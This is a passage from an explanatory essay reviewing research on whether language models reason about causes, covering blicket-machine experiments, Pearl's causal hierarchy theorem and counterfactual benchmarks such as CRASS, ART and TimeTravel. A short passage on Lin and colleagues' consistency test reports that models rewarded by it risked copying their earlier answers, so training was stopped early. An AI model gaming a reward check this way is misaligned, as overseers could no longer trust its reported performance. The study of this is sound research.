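Guessing would score 33%. The late version of GPT-3 scored far below that on the practical question, so it was not choosing at random. It must have kept picking objects like the ruler, as one would expect of a model that follows associations. GPT-4's results are less clear. It scored well below the adults, but the nine points between it and the children are less than twice the standard error, so they could be due to chance. The gap between a model's two scores also shrank, from 51 points for the late GPT-3 to 14 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 7 for GPT-4. *Imitation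 versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023), an earlier version of the article, had no results for GPT-4 and described the models as "much less capable" than both adults and children at the practical question. The published version describes them as "less capable than humans".

Yiu and colleagues say they cannot tell whether GPT-4 did better because it had also trained on images or because of human ratings. The questions are also a problem, because drawing round a cup to get a circle is an old household trick that people have surely written about. A model could have learned the trick from their writing and needed only to apply it to a teapot, which also has a round base.

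### Which objects switch on the light

Another of their tests avoids this problem by using a machine that nobody has seen before. The machine, which psychologists call a blicket detector, lights up and plays music when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. Some machines turn on with any one blicket, while others need two together. The children have to find out which objects are blickets, and cannot get the answer from anything they have been told about real machines.

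Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, let 85 children aged four and five play with an on-screen version. Of the children who first watched demonstrations making it clear that machines could work in either way, 71% then tried enough combinations to settle which objects were blickets, compared with 32% of those whose demonstrations had been ambiguous. All groups picked out blickets better than chance but far from perfectly. About two thirds of the children also put the same objects on in a different order, and some tried the machine with nothing on it. They seem to have considered possibilities that the experimenters had not built in.

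The same group gave the task to GPT-3 and PaLM, a Google model, as a written story that included all the evidence, so the models did not have to gather any themselves. Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, found that when the story had shown both kinds of machine, the models named the right kind in five cases out of six. They were worse at identifying which objects were blickets. GPT-3 included every real blicket but added up to seven wrong objects, some of which belonged to other machines in the story. PaLM did better, and got everything right when given two worked examples that covered both kinds of machine.

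These results are less negative than the later summary by Yiu and colleagues, who wrote that models "did not produce the correct causal overhypotheses", meaning the general rule by which a machine works. By then they had also tried ChatGPT and LaMDA, another Google model, but the article gives no scores for either. The comparison with children is loose, since the group seems to have collected just one answer per model and condition, and the children had to gather their own evidence. Yiu and colleagues also report that some models named the group's earlier articles on blickets as the source of their answers, so the training text already described a machine that was meant to be new to them.

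### Where passing on ends

One objection is that most of what people know about causes is also second-hand. Few people who know that smoking causes cancer have examined any data. Gelpi and Buchsbaum (2022), in *Children as cultural explorers*, point out that human societies depend on adaptations too complex for one generation to develop alone, so every child has to learn from others. Yiu and colleagues agree, and reply that imitation would be useless if nobody ever innovated. That is true of a society, but it doesn't show that someone who learned everything from books doesn't understand causes.

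Stated causes also imply many unstated ones. Suppose a text describes a chain of ten events, each causing the next. It states nine causal links, but there are 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 pairs in which the earlier event contributes to the later one. A reader who can combine links can infer the other 36. Similarly, someone who read the two facts behind aspirin's effect on bleeding in separate books could predict the effect, even if no book mentions it. Those who say that models only pass on explanations have to decide whether this kind of inference counts as passing on. If it does, the view no longer predicts that models can't answer questions nobody has discussed, which is the prediction that set it apart. If it doesn't, GPT-4's answers about quabs are evidence against the view.

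Yiu and colleagues distinguish interpolation, which stays within what is already known, from extrapolation, which goes beyond it. Someone who has seen a two-foot ladder reach a shelf can infer that a taller one will reach a higher shelf, and they treat this as generalising from known actions. Using a teapot to draw a circle, they say, requires broader causal knowledge, such as knowing that tracing an object gives a line in the object's shape. But that is also a known fact, and combining it with the shape of a teapot is hardly a greater leap than the ladder inference, so the difference seems to be one of degree.

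Their definition of innovation requires contact with the world, which suggests a better place to draw the line. The question about the teapot doesn't test innovation in this sense, for children or for models, because nobody learns anything new about teapots by answering it. The light machine does, as long as the child or model can choose what to put on it, because neither can learn from text which objects will light this particular machine today.

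### Newer models that run their own tests

Two of the three psychologists later helped to run that test. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave people and models a machine, four objects and unlimited tries. Two of the objects activated the machine, either individually or only together. The researchers renamed it a "nexiom" machine to avoid associations with the literature on blickets.

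If one object is enough to light the machine, the task is easy, because a player can test the objects one at a time. If the machine needs two objects together, no single object will light it. It is then quicker to put all four on, which lights the machine, and take each off in turn to see whether the light goes out. Adults who only watch somebody else's tests tend to miss rules that require two objects.

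The researchers counted a result as correct only if both the rule and the two objects were right. There are 32 possible combinations of rule and objects, so a lucky guess is unlikely.

| Who ran the tests | One object is enough | Both objects needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
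| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult on the harder rule, and its successful runs took about 10 tests, compared with 11 for successful adults. Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models fell short of the top human performers, whom they define as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. The 24 runs also cover only six arrangements of objects, each repeated four times, which makes them less informative than they look.

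GPT-5 discovered something nobody had written down, so the strong claim that language models can only pass on knowledge is false for GPT-5. The claim may still hold for the models Yiu and colleagues had in mind in 2023. GPT-5 is a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards what works, and that is close to what they meant by truth-seeking. They had said that other kinds of AI system might come nearer to truth-seeking. DeepSeek's chat model, which answers without long working, did little better than guessing on the harder rule. A defender could add that GPT-5 learned how to run an experiment from books, although most scientists also learned this from books.

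A model's success depends on how it searches for an explanation as well as on what it was trained on. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) reports that, in the same kind of task, models that looked less for confirmation of their first idea succeeded more often, and that prompting reasoning models to consider the opposite of their hypothesis raised their scores.

Models have also become better at weighing evidence about causes described to them. Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, tested whether models follow a pattern that statisticians call explaining away. Suppose that it rains on half of all nights, a sprinkler runs on half of them whatever the weather, and either one wets the lawn. If the lawn is wet in the morning, the chance that it rained is two in three. Learning that the sprinkler was on lowers the chance to one in two, because the sprinkler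 already accounts for the wet grass. GPT-4o and Claude adjusted their judgments in this way, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro did not. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) found that models reasoned less consistently when they answered directly or when the question contained irrelevant material, which suggests that wording still affects how they reason about the same causal structure.

Other results fit the transmission view better. Corr2Cause is a test that states which variables are correlated and asks whether a given causal claim follows. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), seventeen models, including GPT-4, scored close to chance on it, and models trained on such questions failed when the questions changed. The models' training data presumably included textbook explanations of the method, but the test requires them to apply it to a case that no textbook covers.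 In *CausalGame* (2026), agents built on language models play games with hidden causes. In one, they redesign drones after seeing only those that survived, so they never see a weakness that destroys every drone it affects. None of the agents reasoned reliably about causes, though some scored well by luck.

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (November 2026) complicates the picture further. Its agents experimented on simulated biological networks with a hidden fault, and could often restore a network to health without identifying the fault. Sometimes they had already collected the evidence needed to identify it and still did not reach the right conclusion. Nobody had described these networks, so the agents could not have taken the repairs from existing text. They had found new rules of thumb without finding the explanations, much as someone can take aspirin for a headache without knowing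 why it works.

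## Can text settle what an intervention would do?

An agent that can experiment finds out what a change does by making it. A base model can learn this only from what people have written in its training text. Elton and the other critics think this is too little. Sutskever thinks enough text will do, and those who see models as passing on explanations think it depends on whether somebody has written the explanation down. A theorem about cause and effect helps show where they disagree.

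### Same records, different drugs

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) presents the causal hierarchy theorem. For any system, knowing exactly how often every combination of events occurs isn't enough to answer every question about interventions. For almost any system, also knowing the result of every possible experiment isn't enough to answer every counterfactual question about particular cases. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes perfect data.

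Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with a drug. In one world, half of all patients take the drug, half survive, and the drug has no effect. A quarter of patients therefore take it and survive, a quarter take it and die, and the same goes for those who don't take it. In another world, there are four equally common kinds of patient:

| Kind of patient | Takes the drug if left to choose | Survives without it | Survives with it |
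|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | No | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Kinds A and D take the drug, and D survives. Kinds B and C don't take it, and C survives. The hospital's records are therefore the same as in the first world, with a quarter of patients in each group. But if the hospital gave everyone the drug, half would survive in the first world and three quarters in the second, because the drug saves patients of kind B, none of whom were taking it.

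A randomised trial would distinguish these two worlds, but not the first from a third in which half of patients survive only if they take the drug and the other half survive only if they don't. In both the first and third worlds, half the patients in each arm of the trial survive. But a patient who took the drug and died would have died anyway in the first world, whereas in the third they would have survived without it.

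The word "almost" allows for exceptions such as a lamp that is on exactly when its switch is on. Experiments on that lamp also settle whether it would have been on last night had someone flipped the switch. A causal system picked at random from any smooth spread of possibilities has zero chance of being such an exception. The claim about observation and intervention has no exceptions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also shows that observed frequencies never fix the results of every intervention unless one assumes something about the causes.

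Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading their theorem as a general ban on learning about causes from observation. The assumptions needed can be modest, as another of their examples shows. In a hospital's records, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Yet if the doctors gave it to everyone, only 25% would survive, and if they gave it to nobody, 40% would. The drug helps patients who are naturally resistant to the disease and harms the rest. Most resistant patients have high blood pressure, and the doctors mostly prescribe the drug to people with high blood pressure.

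An analyst who has only the survival figures for patients with and without the drug would recommend it. Suppose the analyst then learns that the doctors go by blood pressure, and by nothing else that bears on survival. The records show that 23.75% of patients have high blood pressure. Among patients who take the drug, all of those with high blood pressure survive, and about 1.6% of the others do. The analyst can now weight these two rates by how common high blood pressure is among all patients, just as the ice-cream seller should have weighted by the weather:

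0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 ≈ 0.25

This answer is correct, and the analyst didn't need an experiment to reach it. A doctor could state the deciding fact in one sentence of a letter.

### What text adds to records

Zečević and colleagues give the theorem as one reason to think that language models are not causal. *Can Foundation Models Talk Causality?* (2022) raises the difficulty that the training data may themselves contain the causal assumptions the theorem requires.

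The theorem applies to what a language model can learn about the process that produces the text. However well a model learns which words follow which, it can't be sure from this what people would write if, say, a government paid every author to praise aspirin. But most what-if questions are about aspirin itself, and for those the text contains reports by people who have observed the world, intervened in it and thought about it. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) argues that the patterns in scientific writing follow real causes because the writers understood them, so a model can learn a good deal about causes without running experiments.

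Some of these reports are more useful than others. The report of a randomised trial gives the result of an intervention, and a model that has learned it can answer a question about the same intervention. Reports of accidents and everyday decisions are less reliable, because people usually have a reason for changing something, and that reason may also affect what happens next. People are also more likely to write about the car that broke down than about the one that kept going. Explanations are the most useful, because they cover interventions nobody has made. Someone who has read that bleach sinks in petrol and doesn't burn can answer Elton's question about the fuel tank even if no driver has made that mistake.

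Text leaves other questions open. If a chemist makes a new compound, existing chemistry may suggest that it is poisonous but not whether it causes headaches in one patient in fifty. Someone who had read every book would, like the model, need a trial to find out. Existing theories would conflict about the effects of ending trade with France, and text would provide their different answers but no way to choose between them. A report that a drug works in half of all patients can't settle whether it would have saved a particular one.

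Knowing every cause is also not enough if a model is wrong about how common things are. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the model's answers about interventions are then not guaranteed to be correct. In the hospital example, suppose a model knows how the doctors choose and how each group of patients fares, but believes that half of all patients have high blood pressure. It would calculate that 51% survive if everyone gets the drug and 50% if nobody does, and conclude that the drug makes hardly any difference. In fact, giving it to everyone would kill 15 more patients in every hundred.

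### Whether a fixed body of text leaves a model confused

Some researchers accept that text contains a lot of causal information but doubt that a model will learn to use it from a fixed body of text. They call a model causally confused if it is wrong about what causes what. Their 2022 argument starts from the fact that training rewards any pattern that improves predictions, whether or not it reflects a cause.

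They also argue that more varied data won't solve the problem. Suppose one hospital prescribes the drug by blood pressure, so 74% of the patients who take it survive, while another prescribes it at random, so 25% survive. A model trained on equal numbers of these patients from both, without knowing which hospital each came from, would estimate their survival rate at about 50%. That is wrong for both hospitals, and more records from either would not correct it.

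The trouble gets worse when people use the model to make decisions, because its actions then change the patterns it learned. Even writing text can do this. In the training data, whoever wrote the opening of a case report had usually seen the patient. If a model writes the opening itself and gets the diagnosis wrong, it may continue as though a doctor had made that diagnosis, treating its own guess as evidence.

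One objection is that a case report often names the hospital or gives enough detail to guess it, so a model can learn that survival rates differ between places. It can even infer that some unmentioned factor must lie behind several patterns. Those who make the argument about confusion reply that a model which only observes can propose hidden factors but can't find out which proposal is right. Gregor Mendel inferred hereditary factors that nobody could see, but he did so by choosing which pea plants to cross. This is a good reply for a model trained on measurements of peas, but a model trained on text can also learn from reports of Mendel's experiments.

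A model can be right to rely on a non-causal pattern. A mention of shorts in a diary helps predict what comes next, such as a mention of ice cream, but getting people to wear shorts wouldn't sell more ice cream. A good predictor of text would learn both facts, so the practical problem is whether it uses the right one when asked. In 2022, the researchers who made this argument thought the problem probably called for further training, but they weren't sure it could repair what a model had already learned.

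### The reply from compression

Sutskever's argument about compression suggests that the confusion should clear up by itself, because one real cause can replace many shallow patterns.

Emadi (2026), in *The Causal Description Gap*, shows when this fails. Imagine a hundred lamps that are always either all on or all off, each half the time. One of them goes on and off at random, and each of the others copies one other lamp. There are 100^99 ways to connect them, and all of these look the same to somebody who only watches. To record what the lamps are doing, one needs a single bit each time. To specify the connections, one needs about

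99 × log2(100) ≈ 658 bits

and since knowing the connections doesn't help to predict what the watcher sees, a good compressor would leave them out. The way to discover them is to force each lamp off in turn while the rest are lit, and see which others go out.

This changes if the text includes an electrician's notes on which lamps went out when. The connections then help to predict the notes, so a model that has learned the connections needs fewer bits to encode the notes. Emadi makes a similar exception for tests that supply a description of the causes. The reply from compression therefore works for subjects where people have written down the results of their interventions or how the system works, and fails where they have only described what they saw.

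*Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) tested how the share of training data that comes from interventions affects what models learn. It used artificial worlds where two things tend to move in opposite directions, although raising one actually raises the other. With six shares, increasing from none to all of the data, the models' scores for getting the direction of the effect right were 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. Models trained only on interventions did no better than models trained only on observations, so having the necessary information in the training data doesn't ensure that a model learns from it. All the scores are round tenths, which suggests a small number of test cases, so the dip in the middle may be chance.

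### What an agent must know to adapt

The hierarchy theorem concerns what someone can learn from data. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what must be true of an agent that makes good decisions when its surroundings change. The agent sees some facts about its surroundings, makes a decision and gets a score. Somebody then changes the surroundings, tells the agent what has changed, and has it decide again without further training. Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent does nearly as well as possible after every change of a certain kind, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the surroundings from its decisions alone.

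A simple bet shows how this can work. A gambler wins £1 for correctly predicting whether a bell will ring. The experimenter announces that with probability *q* she will press a switch, and that otherwise she will hold the bell still. Suppose that pressing the switch rings the bell 80% of the time. Then the chance of a ring is 0.8 × *q*, and the gambler should bet on a ring when this is more than a half, which means when *q* is above 0.625. The observer raises *q* slowly, sees the gambler change bets at 0.625, and calculates

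0.5 ÷ 0.625 = 0.8

The observer has learned how strongly the switch affects the bell without touching either. If the gambler is slightly careless but never gives up more than 4p of expected winnings on a bet, the change must come between 0.6 and 0.65, and the observer's estimate will be between 0.77 and 0.83. Richens and Everitt prove in general that when the agent's losses are small, the error in the reconstructed model is at most proportional to them.

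The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The agent must cope with changes to every part of the surroundings that affects its score, and with random mixtures of such changes.
- Its decision must not alter the things that determine the score. Making a diagnosis usually meets this condition, but driving a car does not.
- The best decision must depend on the state of the surroundings, because an agent that can always make the same choice has no need to know anything.
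- The theorem leaves out a few finely balanced cases, such as a factor that makes results more variable without changing the average.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had a certain treatment. If the doctor can judge these patients' risks well without trial and error, the doctor must know roughly how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms. The same would be true of a machine.

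This supports Sutskever's view up to a point. A model that nearly always answered what-if questions correctly, over a wide enough range of changes, would have to contain the causal information in some form. But the theorem doesn't show that training on text would produce such a model, and Richens and Everitt stress that an agent can't learn causes that its training data leave undetermined. A "causal model" in this sense also need not be an explanation in Deutsch's sense. An enormous table listing the best decision after each possible change would qualify as a causal model, because an observer could extract the same information from it.

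Richens and Everitt expected to be able to drop the condition that rules out driving. *General agents contain world models* (2025), which they wrote with two colleagues, considers agents that act on their surroundings. It argues that an agent able to reach a wide range of goals over many steps must have learned to predict how its surroundings respond to its actions. This, too, is a claim about capable agents, and it does not show how to train them.

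### Making a change and undoing it

In a medical trial, each patient either gets the drug or doesn't, so researchers never see what would have happened to that patient otherwise. In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) think language models face a similar problem with questions, which may leave the facts as they are or change one of them. They assume that the training text contains only questions that leave the facts unchanged, along with their answers, so the model learns to answer those but has no examples to learn from when a premise changes.

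This diagnosis is too sweeping. Training text is full of answers under changed premises, including physics textbooks that ask how a stone would fall on Mars. Lin and colleagues' illustration is also awkward. They ask whether 6 is divisible by 2, and then whether it would be if 6 were a prime number. Nobody has settled what arithmetic would be like if 6 were prime, so it isn't clear what a correct answer would be. The weaker claim that text covers some premises much more extensively than others is more plausible, and it is enough to explain why a model might do worse when a premise changes.

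One test of a model's counterfactual answers doesn't require anyone to know the right answers. The model answers a question, changes something in it and answers again, then reverses the change and answers a third time. It passes if its first and third answers agree. For example, a model asked how much a shop takes from selling 12 cakes at £3 each should answer £36. If it then raises the price to £4, it should answer £48, and when it changes the price back to £3, it should answer £36 again.

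A model can pass this test for bad reasons. It could answer £50 to the second question and still return to £36, or just copy its first answer, and a model that answered "7" to everything would always pass. Lin and colleagues note that using the test as a reward in training risks copying, because the model has access to its earlier answer, and they had to stop training early to prevent it. They also suggest asking the three questions separately, so that the model has no earlier answer to copy, but this takes more computing.

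Lin and colleagues tried the test on six fairly small models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. On school arithmetic problems, most of the models were right more often than they were consistent. On questions about short computer programs, they were generally consistent more often than they were right, and on competition mathematics both scores were low. Lin and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised much of the school arithmetic, a well-known set of problems. They may be right, but the examples they print suggest another reason for the inconsistency. When the first and third answers differed, the model had usually made a mistake in reversing its own change. Someone might know exactly how the shop's takings depend on the price and still make that kind of mistake.

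The test was more useful as a filter. Lin and colleagues had the models keep answering until the first and third answers agreed, which took about four attempts on average. This raised scores on arithmetic problems with an added condition and on those with irrelevant information, although the Qwen models did worse on the latter until the researchers removed the worked examples from the instructions. On altered programs, it helped the Llama models and harmed the others. It made little difference on the original arithmetic problems.

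Choosing among their own answers improved the models' results, which suggests that they could often work out the effect of a changed premise but did not do so reliably. Without that ability, choosing among answers could not have helped much.

### What follows for GPT-2 and GPT-3

The hierarchy theorem can't explain most of the mistakes that GPT-2 and GPT-3 made. Counting trophies, or working out what ten dilutions do to hot sauce or how an eclipse looks from the Moon, doesn't require data from experiments. The training text almost certainly contained enough information to answer these questions, but the models failed to use it, so their failures are poor evidence that text is the wrong kind of data. Larger models trained on much the same kind of text could do better on such questions without contradicting the theorem.

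We can't learn much about the two models from Richens and Everitt's results either. GPT-3's answers about the grape juice changed with the wording, so it was far from the reliable agent their theorem requires. Its good answers therefore aren't enough to infer that it had a causal model, though it may still have learned something about the causes of poisoning.

The theorem does limit GPT-2 and GPT-3 on questions that no text settles. Neither could run an experiment, so any right answer about an untested compound would have been partly luck. A careful chemist in the same position would say that nobody knows yet, but a base model would write whatever text the prompt made likely.

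## Do models reason from the premise or from familiar associations?

A what-if question states a premise, but its words often suggest an answer by themselves. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) includes a multiple-choice question about what would have happened if a woman who sees a fire had touched it. The options include that she would have been burned and that she would not. Someone who reasons from the premise chooses "burned", but so does a model that has only learned that "touched", "fire" and "burned" tend to occur together. To tell which a model is doing, a tester needs a question in which the premise and the familiar association lead to different answers. For example, if the woman had touched a painting of a fire, a model that relied on association might still answer that she would have been burned.

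Jörg Frohberg and Frank Binder's CRASS (2022) mostly doesn't show whether a model reasons from the premise or from familiar associations. Its multiple-choice questions, made from counterfactual statements, are much like the one about the fire, and models soon did well on them. According to *Orca 2* (2023), GPT-4 scored 94.53% without seeing any worked examples. Wizwand's *Counterfactual Reasoning on CRASS*, an online table of published scores, lists ChatGPT at 85.77% and Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat-70B at 74.82%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 274 questions, of which GPT-4 would have missed 15.

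Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CausalEval*, also tested whether models did better on CRASS when they wrote out their reasoning first. The open model Mistral-7B improved from 56.7% to 71.7%, while Gemma-2-9B scored 76.7% either way. The percentages fit a sample of 60 questions, so Mistral answered nine more correctly. A score like GPT-4's shows that a model rarely picks a silly option, but not that it got the answer from the premise.

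### Explaining what happened in between

The same weakness appears with questions about why something happened. For *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning*, Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) took the first and last sentences of about 20,000 very short stories and had people write what might have happened in between. Other people then changed up to five words of an explanation to make it implausible. The resulting test, ART, shows a model the two sentences, and the model must choose between a good explanation and a bad one. In one example, Jenny leaves a window open a crack when she goes to work and comes home to a mess, most likely because a burglar got in.

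People chose correctly 91.4% of the time, and guessing would score 50%. The best model, BERT, which Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in missing words, scored 68.9%. GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, scored 63.1%, although both models had trained on other ART stories.

Another of their examples shows how association leads to the wrong choice. Carl goes to a shop desperate for flour tortillas and leaves very frustrated. Either the cashier was rude, or the shop had only corn tortillas. The rule for weighing the two is

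P(explanation | opening, ending) ∝ P(explanation | opening) × P(ending | explanation, opening)

Suppose that each event has a 5% chance of happening on Carl's trip. A rude cashier leaves 30% of customers very frustrated. Having only corn tortillas would frustrate Carl 80% of the time, because he came for the other kind, but it would frustrate only 1% of shoppers in general. Then

Rude cashier: 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015

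Only corn tortillas, for Carl: 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04

Only corn tortillas, for any shopper: 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005

A model that processes each sentence separately uses the last figure and names the cashier as the cause. To answer correctly, it has to take into account why Carl went to the shop when interpreting his mood.

BERT seems to have made little use of the story's opening. It scored 66.6% when it saw only the ending and the two explanations, about two points lower than when it also saw the opening. It scored 59.5% when it saw only the explanations, so their wording revealed some of the answers.

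But the gap between BERT and people is partly due to the test's design. To remove giveaways, Bhagavatula and colleagues kept a pair of explanations that BERT had trouble telling apart for each story. Before this filtering, BERT scored 88%. When they filtered with GPT instead, BERT scored 72% when it processed both sentences together and 65% when it had to process them separately, so it did sometimes combine them. Marcus and Davis had a similar problem when they dropped the prompts that a text-adventure game answered well.

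In a harder task, the model had to write the explanation itself. Judges accepted 96% of the explanations that people wrote and 45% of those from the best system based on GPT-2, a gap that filtering can't explain.

### Rewriting a story after one change

*Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation* (Qin, Bosselut and colleagues, 2019) used five-sentence stories from the same collection. One person changed the second sentence, and another rewrote the last three, altering as little as possible. In one story, Pierre loves Halloween and decides to be a vampire, so he gets a black cape. If he decides to be a werewolf instead, he needs a brown sweater, but he still loves Halloween. A good rewrite has to change whatever depends on the costume and leave everything else alone. The dataset, TimeTravel, contains 29,849 such rewritings.

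The researchers tested 14 versions of GPT and GPT-2. People rated 100 endings from each version on a three-point scale for whether the ending fit the changed sentence and whether it kept to the original plot.

| Who wrote the ending | Respects the change | Keeps to the original plot |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.52 | 2.55 |
| GPT-2, no further training | 2.05 | 1.62 |
| GPT-2, trained further on the stories | 2.07 | 1.79 |
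| GPT-2, trained on human rewrites | 1.82 | 2.62 |

GPT-2's scores of 2.05 and 2.07 are weak evidence of how well it handles what-if reasoning, because these versions never saw the original ending. They received only the first sentence and the changed second one, and continued them as a new story. The version trained on 16,752 human rewrites did see the original ending, and it mostly copied it. In one story, Rob trips over another player at his first football match, apologises, and plays the best game of his life. In the changed story, he takes up the guitar instead. The trained GPT-2 kept the plot and replaced the football words with music words, so Rob "accidentally tripped over the guitar during the song", apologised to the other person, and ended up "playing the best song of his life".

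BLEU, a standard automatic measure that counts the runs of words a text shares with a human-written answer, would have rewarded this. The trained GPT-2 scored 76.6 on it, while people scored 65.1, and BLEU scores correlated slightly negatively with the ratings for respecting the change. Researchers still use both datasets. *DTO* (2026) trains models to rewrite stories from TimeTravel and ART, and *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) includes 400 items from ART. Both datasets have been public since 2019, so a high score from a recent model could partly reflect contamination of its training data.

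### Cats that eat cabbages

Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, designed their tests to separate the effect of the premise from that of single words. They gave each model the start of a passage and compared the probabilities it assigned to two possible next words. They adapted some sentences from eye-tracking experiments on reading and generated thousands more from templates. They tested no people themselves, so there is no human score. The models were GPT-2, a late version of GPT-3, and three that learned by filling in missing words: BERT, RoBERTa and MPNet.

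The first experiment tests whether a model can follow a premise that contradicts familiar associations. One passage begins "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them", then describes what families would feed cats, with either "fish" or "cabbages" as the next word. A comparison passage begins "Because cats are carnivores". A model that uses the premise should favour "cabbages" in the first passage and "fish" in the second.

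A model might also give "cabbages" a higher probability just because the word "vegetarians" makes any vegetable more likely in the next few words. The second experiment therefore keeps the sentence about vegetarian cats but continues with "In reality, families feed cats with". The right word is now "fish", though "vegetarians" still makes "cabbages" more likely. The table gives the percentage of template sentences in which each model gave "cabbages" a higher probability than "fish".

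| Model | Because cats are carnivores (right answer: fish) | If cats were vegetarians (right answer: cabbages) | If cats were vegetarians, then "In reality" (right answer: fish) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.5% | 71.3% | 28.0% |
| MPNet | 15.6% | 66.9% | 58.1% |
| RoBERTa | 26.5% | 61.4% | 57.3% |
| GPT-2 | 29.5% | 53.7% | 51.9% |
| BERT | 14.3% | 34.2% | 39.4% |

All five models moved towards cabbages when the premise made cats vegetarian. When the passage returned to reality, only GPT-3 moved most of the way back to fish. The other four barely changed their answers, so they were mainly responding to the word "vegetarians" rather than reasoning from the premise.

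The third experiment refers only to "the pets", which might eat anything, so a model can't rely on knowledge about cats. One version begins "If the pets were vegetarians" and the other "Because the pets are vegetarians". Both then say what people "in fact" feed them. The "if" version implies that the pets are not vegetarians, so the right word is fish, while in the "because" version it is cabbages. The word "vegetarians" appears in both, so a model can identify the right word only from the grammar.

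GPT-3 favoured fish in 47.6% of the "if" passages and 32.2% of the "because" passages. The gap was smaller for the other models, at nine points for MPNet, about four for GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and zero for BERT. GPT-3 therefore made some use of the grammar, but not much. Without any first sentence, it favoured fish 73.8% of the time. Adding "if the pets were vegetarians" should have left that preference unchanged or strengthened it, but the preference fell by 26 points.

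On the original sentences from the eye-movement research, GPT-3's gap was larger, at 62.5% against 33.3%. But these percentages are consistent with a sample of only 24 pairs of passages. GPT-3 got both halves right in 7 pairs (29.2%), while guessing would get 6 on average.

### Why GPT-3 came out differently

Li and colleagues altered the passages further to find out why GPT-3 did better on the eye-movement sentences. They suspected that the words in these sentences were associated with both possible endings. In one example, Helen's bank balance would be in credit if she had received her student loan, and she is either worried or happy when she checks it. "Student loan" could suggest either feeling, so the two associations may cancel out, leaving the grammar to determine GPT-3's choice. In the template sentences, "vegetarians" always makes "cabbages" more likely.

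GPT-3's answers depended a lot on which words were nearby. Researchers tested this with passages about a pet that loved vegetables. GPT-3 favoured fish in 34.8% of the "if" versions and 27.3% of the "because" versions. When they changed the wording to "vegetables rather than meat", these figures rose to 48.5% and 47.0%. Mentioning meat made fish more likely in both versions, and the difference between them almost disappeared. When they moved the meat to the start of the sentence, further from the word GPT-3 had to predict, the figures were 28.5% and 33.8%, so the difference was now in the wrong direction.

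GPT-3 did use some grammatical cues correctly. Changing "people feed the pet" to "people would feed the pet" keeps the passage in the imagined world, where cabbages are the correct answer. With this change, GPT-3's preference for fish fell from 34.8% to 14.0%. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may understand counterfactual sentences, or it may have seen enough text to learn how "if" and "because" change which words tend to follow.

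The models differed in both size and training, and either could account for the result. Li and colleagues used the smallest version of GPT-2, which is over a thousand times smaller than the GPT-3 of 2020. The version of GPT-3 they name, text-davinci-003, is also instruction-tuned. OpenAI released it in November 2022, after the dates Li and colleagues give for the experiments, so they may have used an earlier version.

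They also report that models set their knowledge aside more readily when that knowledge was stronger, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.91. But as they describe the calculation, both quantities are the log-probability of "cabbages" minus that of "fish", first without the premise and then with it. A positive correlation would then mean that models which leaned towards "cabbages" without the premise also tended to do so with it. We would expect this if old preferences persisted, so it doesn't show that knowing more about cats helps a model imagine vegetarian ones.

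### What makes a mop a mop

In 2004, the psychologist Sergio Chaigneau and two colleagues published a test of whether people's idea of an object includes how it works. In one scenario, Jane wants to wipe up a spill and makes something for the job, a bundle of thick cloth on a long stick. Later John finds it and presses the cloth against some spilt water. Four other versions each spoil one detail:

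- The object's history: the cloth got stuck to the stick by accident while Jane was clearing the attic.
- Its structure: the bundle is made of plastic bags.
- John's goal: he is looking for food and picks the object up absent-mindedly.
- John's action: he holds it upside down and presses the bare wood against the water.

People rated each version from 1 to 7 on whether it was right to call the object a mop, whether the scenario showed what a mop is for, and whether the water got wiped up. According to the theory behind the test, the object's history matters mainly because it determines the object's structure, and John's goal matters mainly because it determines what he does. If people think this way, they should give lower ratings when the object is made of plastic bags than when it was made by accident, and lower ratings when the mop is upside down than when John uses it absent-mindedly.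 The human ratings followed this pattern.

Musker and Pavlick (2023), in *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4*, gave both models the scenarios about mops and similar ones about pencils and whistles. They measured how closely each model's ordering of the spoiled scenarios agreed with people's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. GPT-4 reached 0.88 with yes-or-no answers and 0.92 with the seven-point scale, while GPT-3 reached 0.81 and 0.67 respectively.

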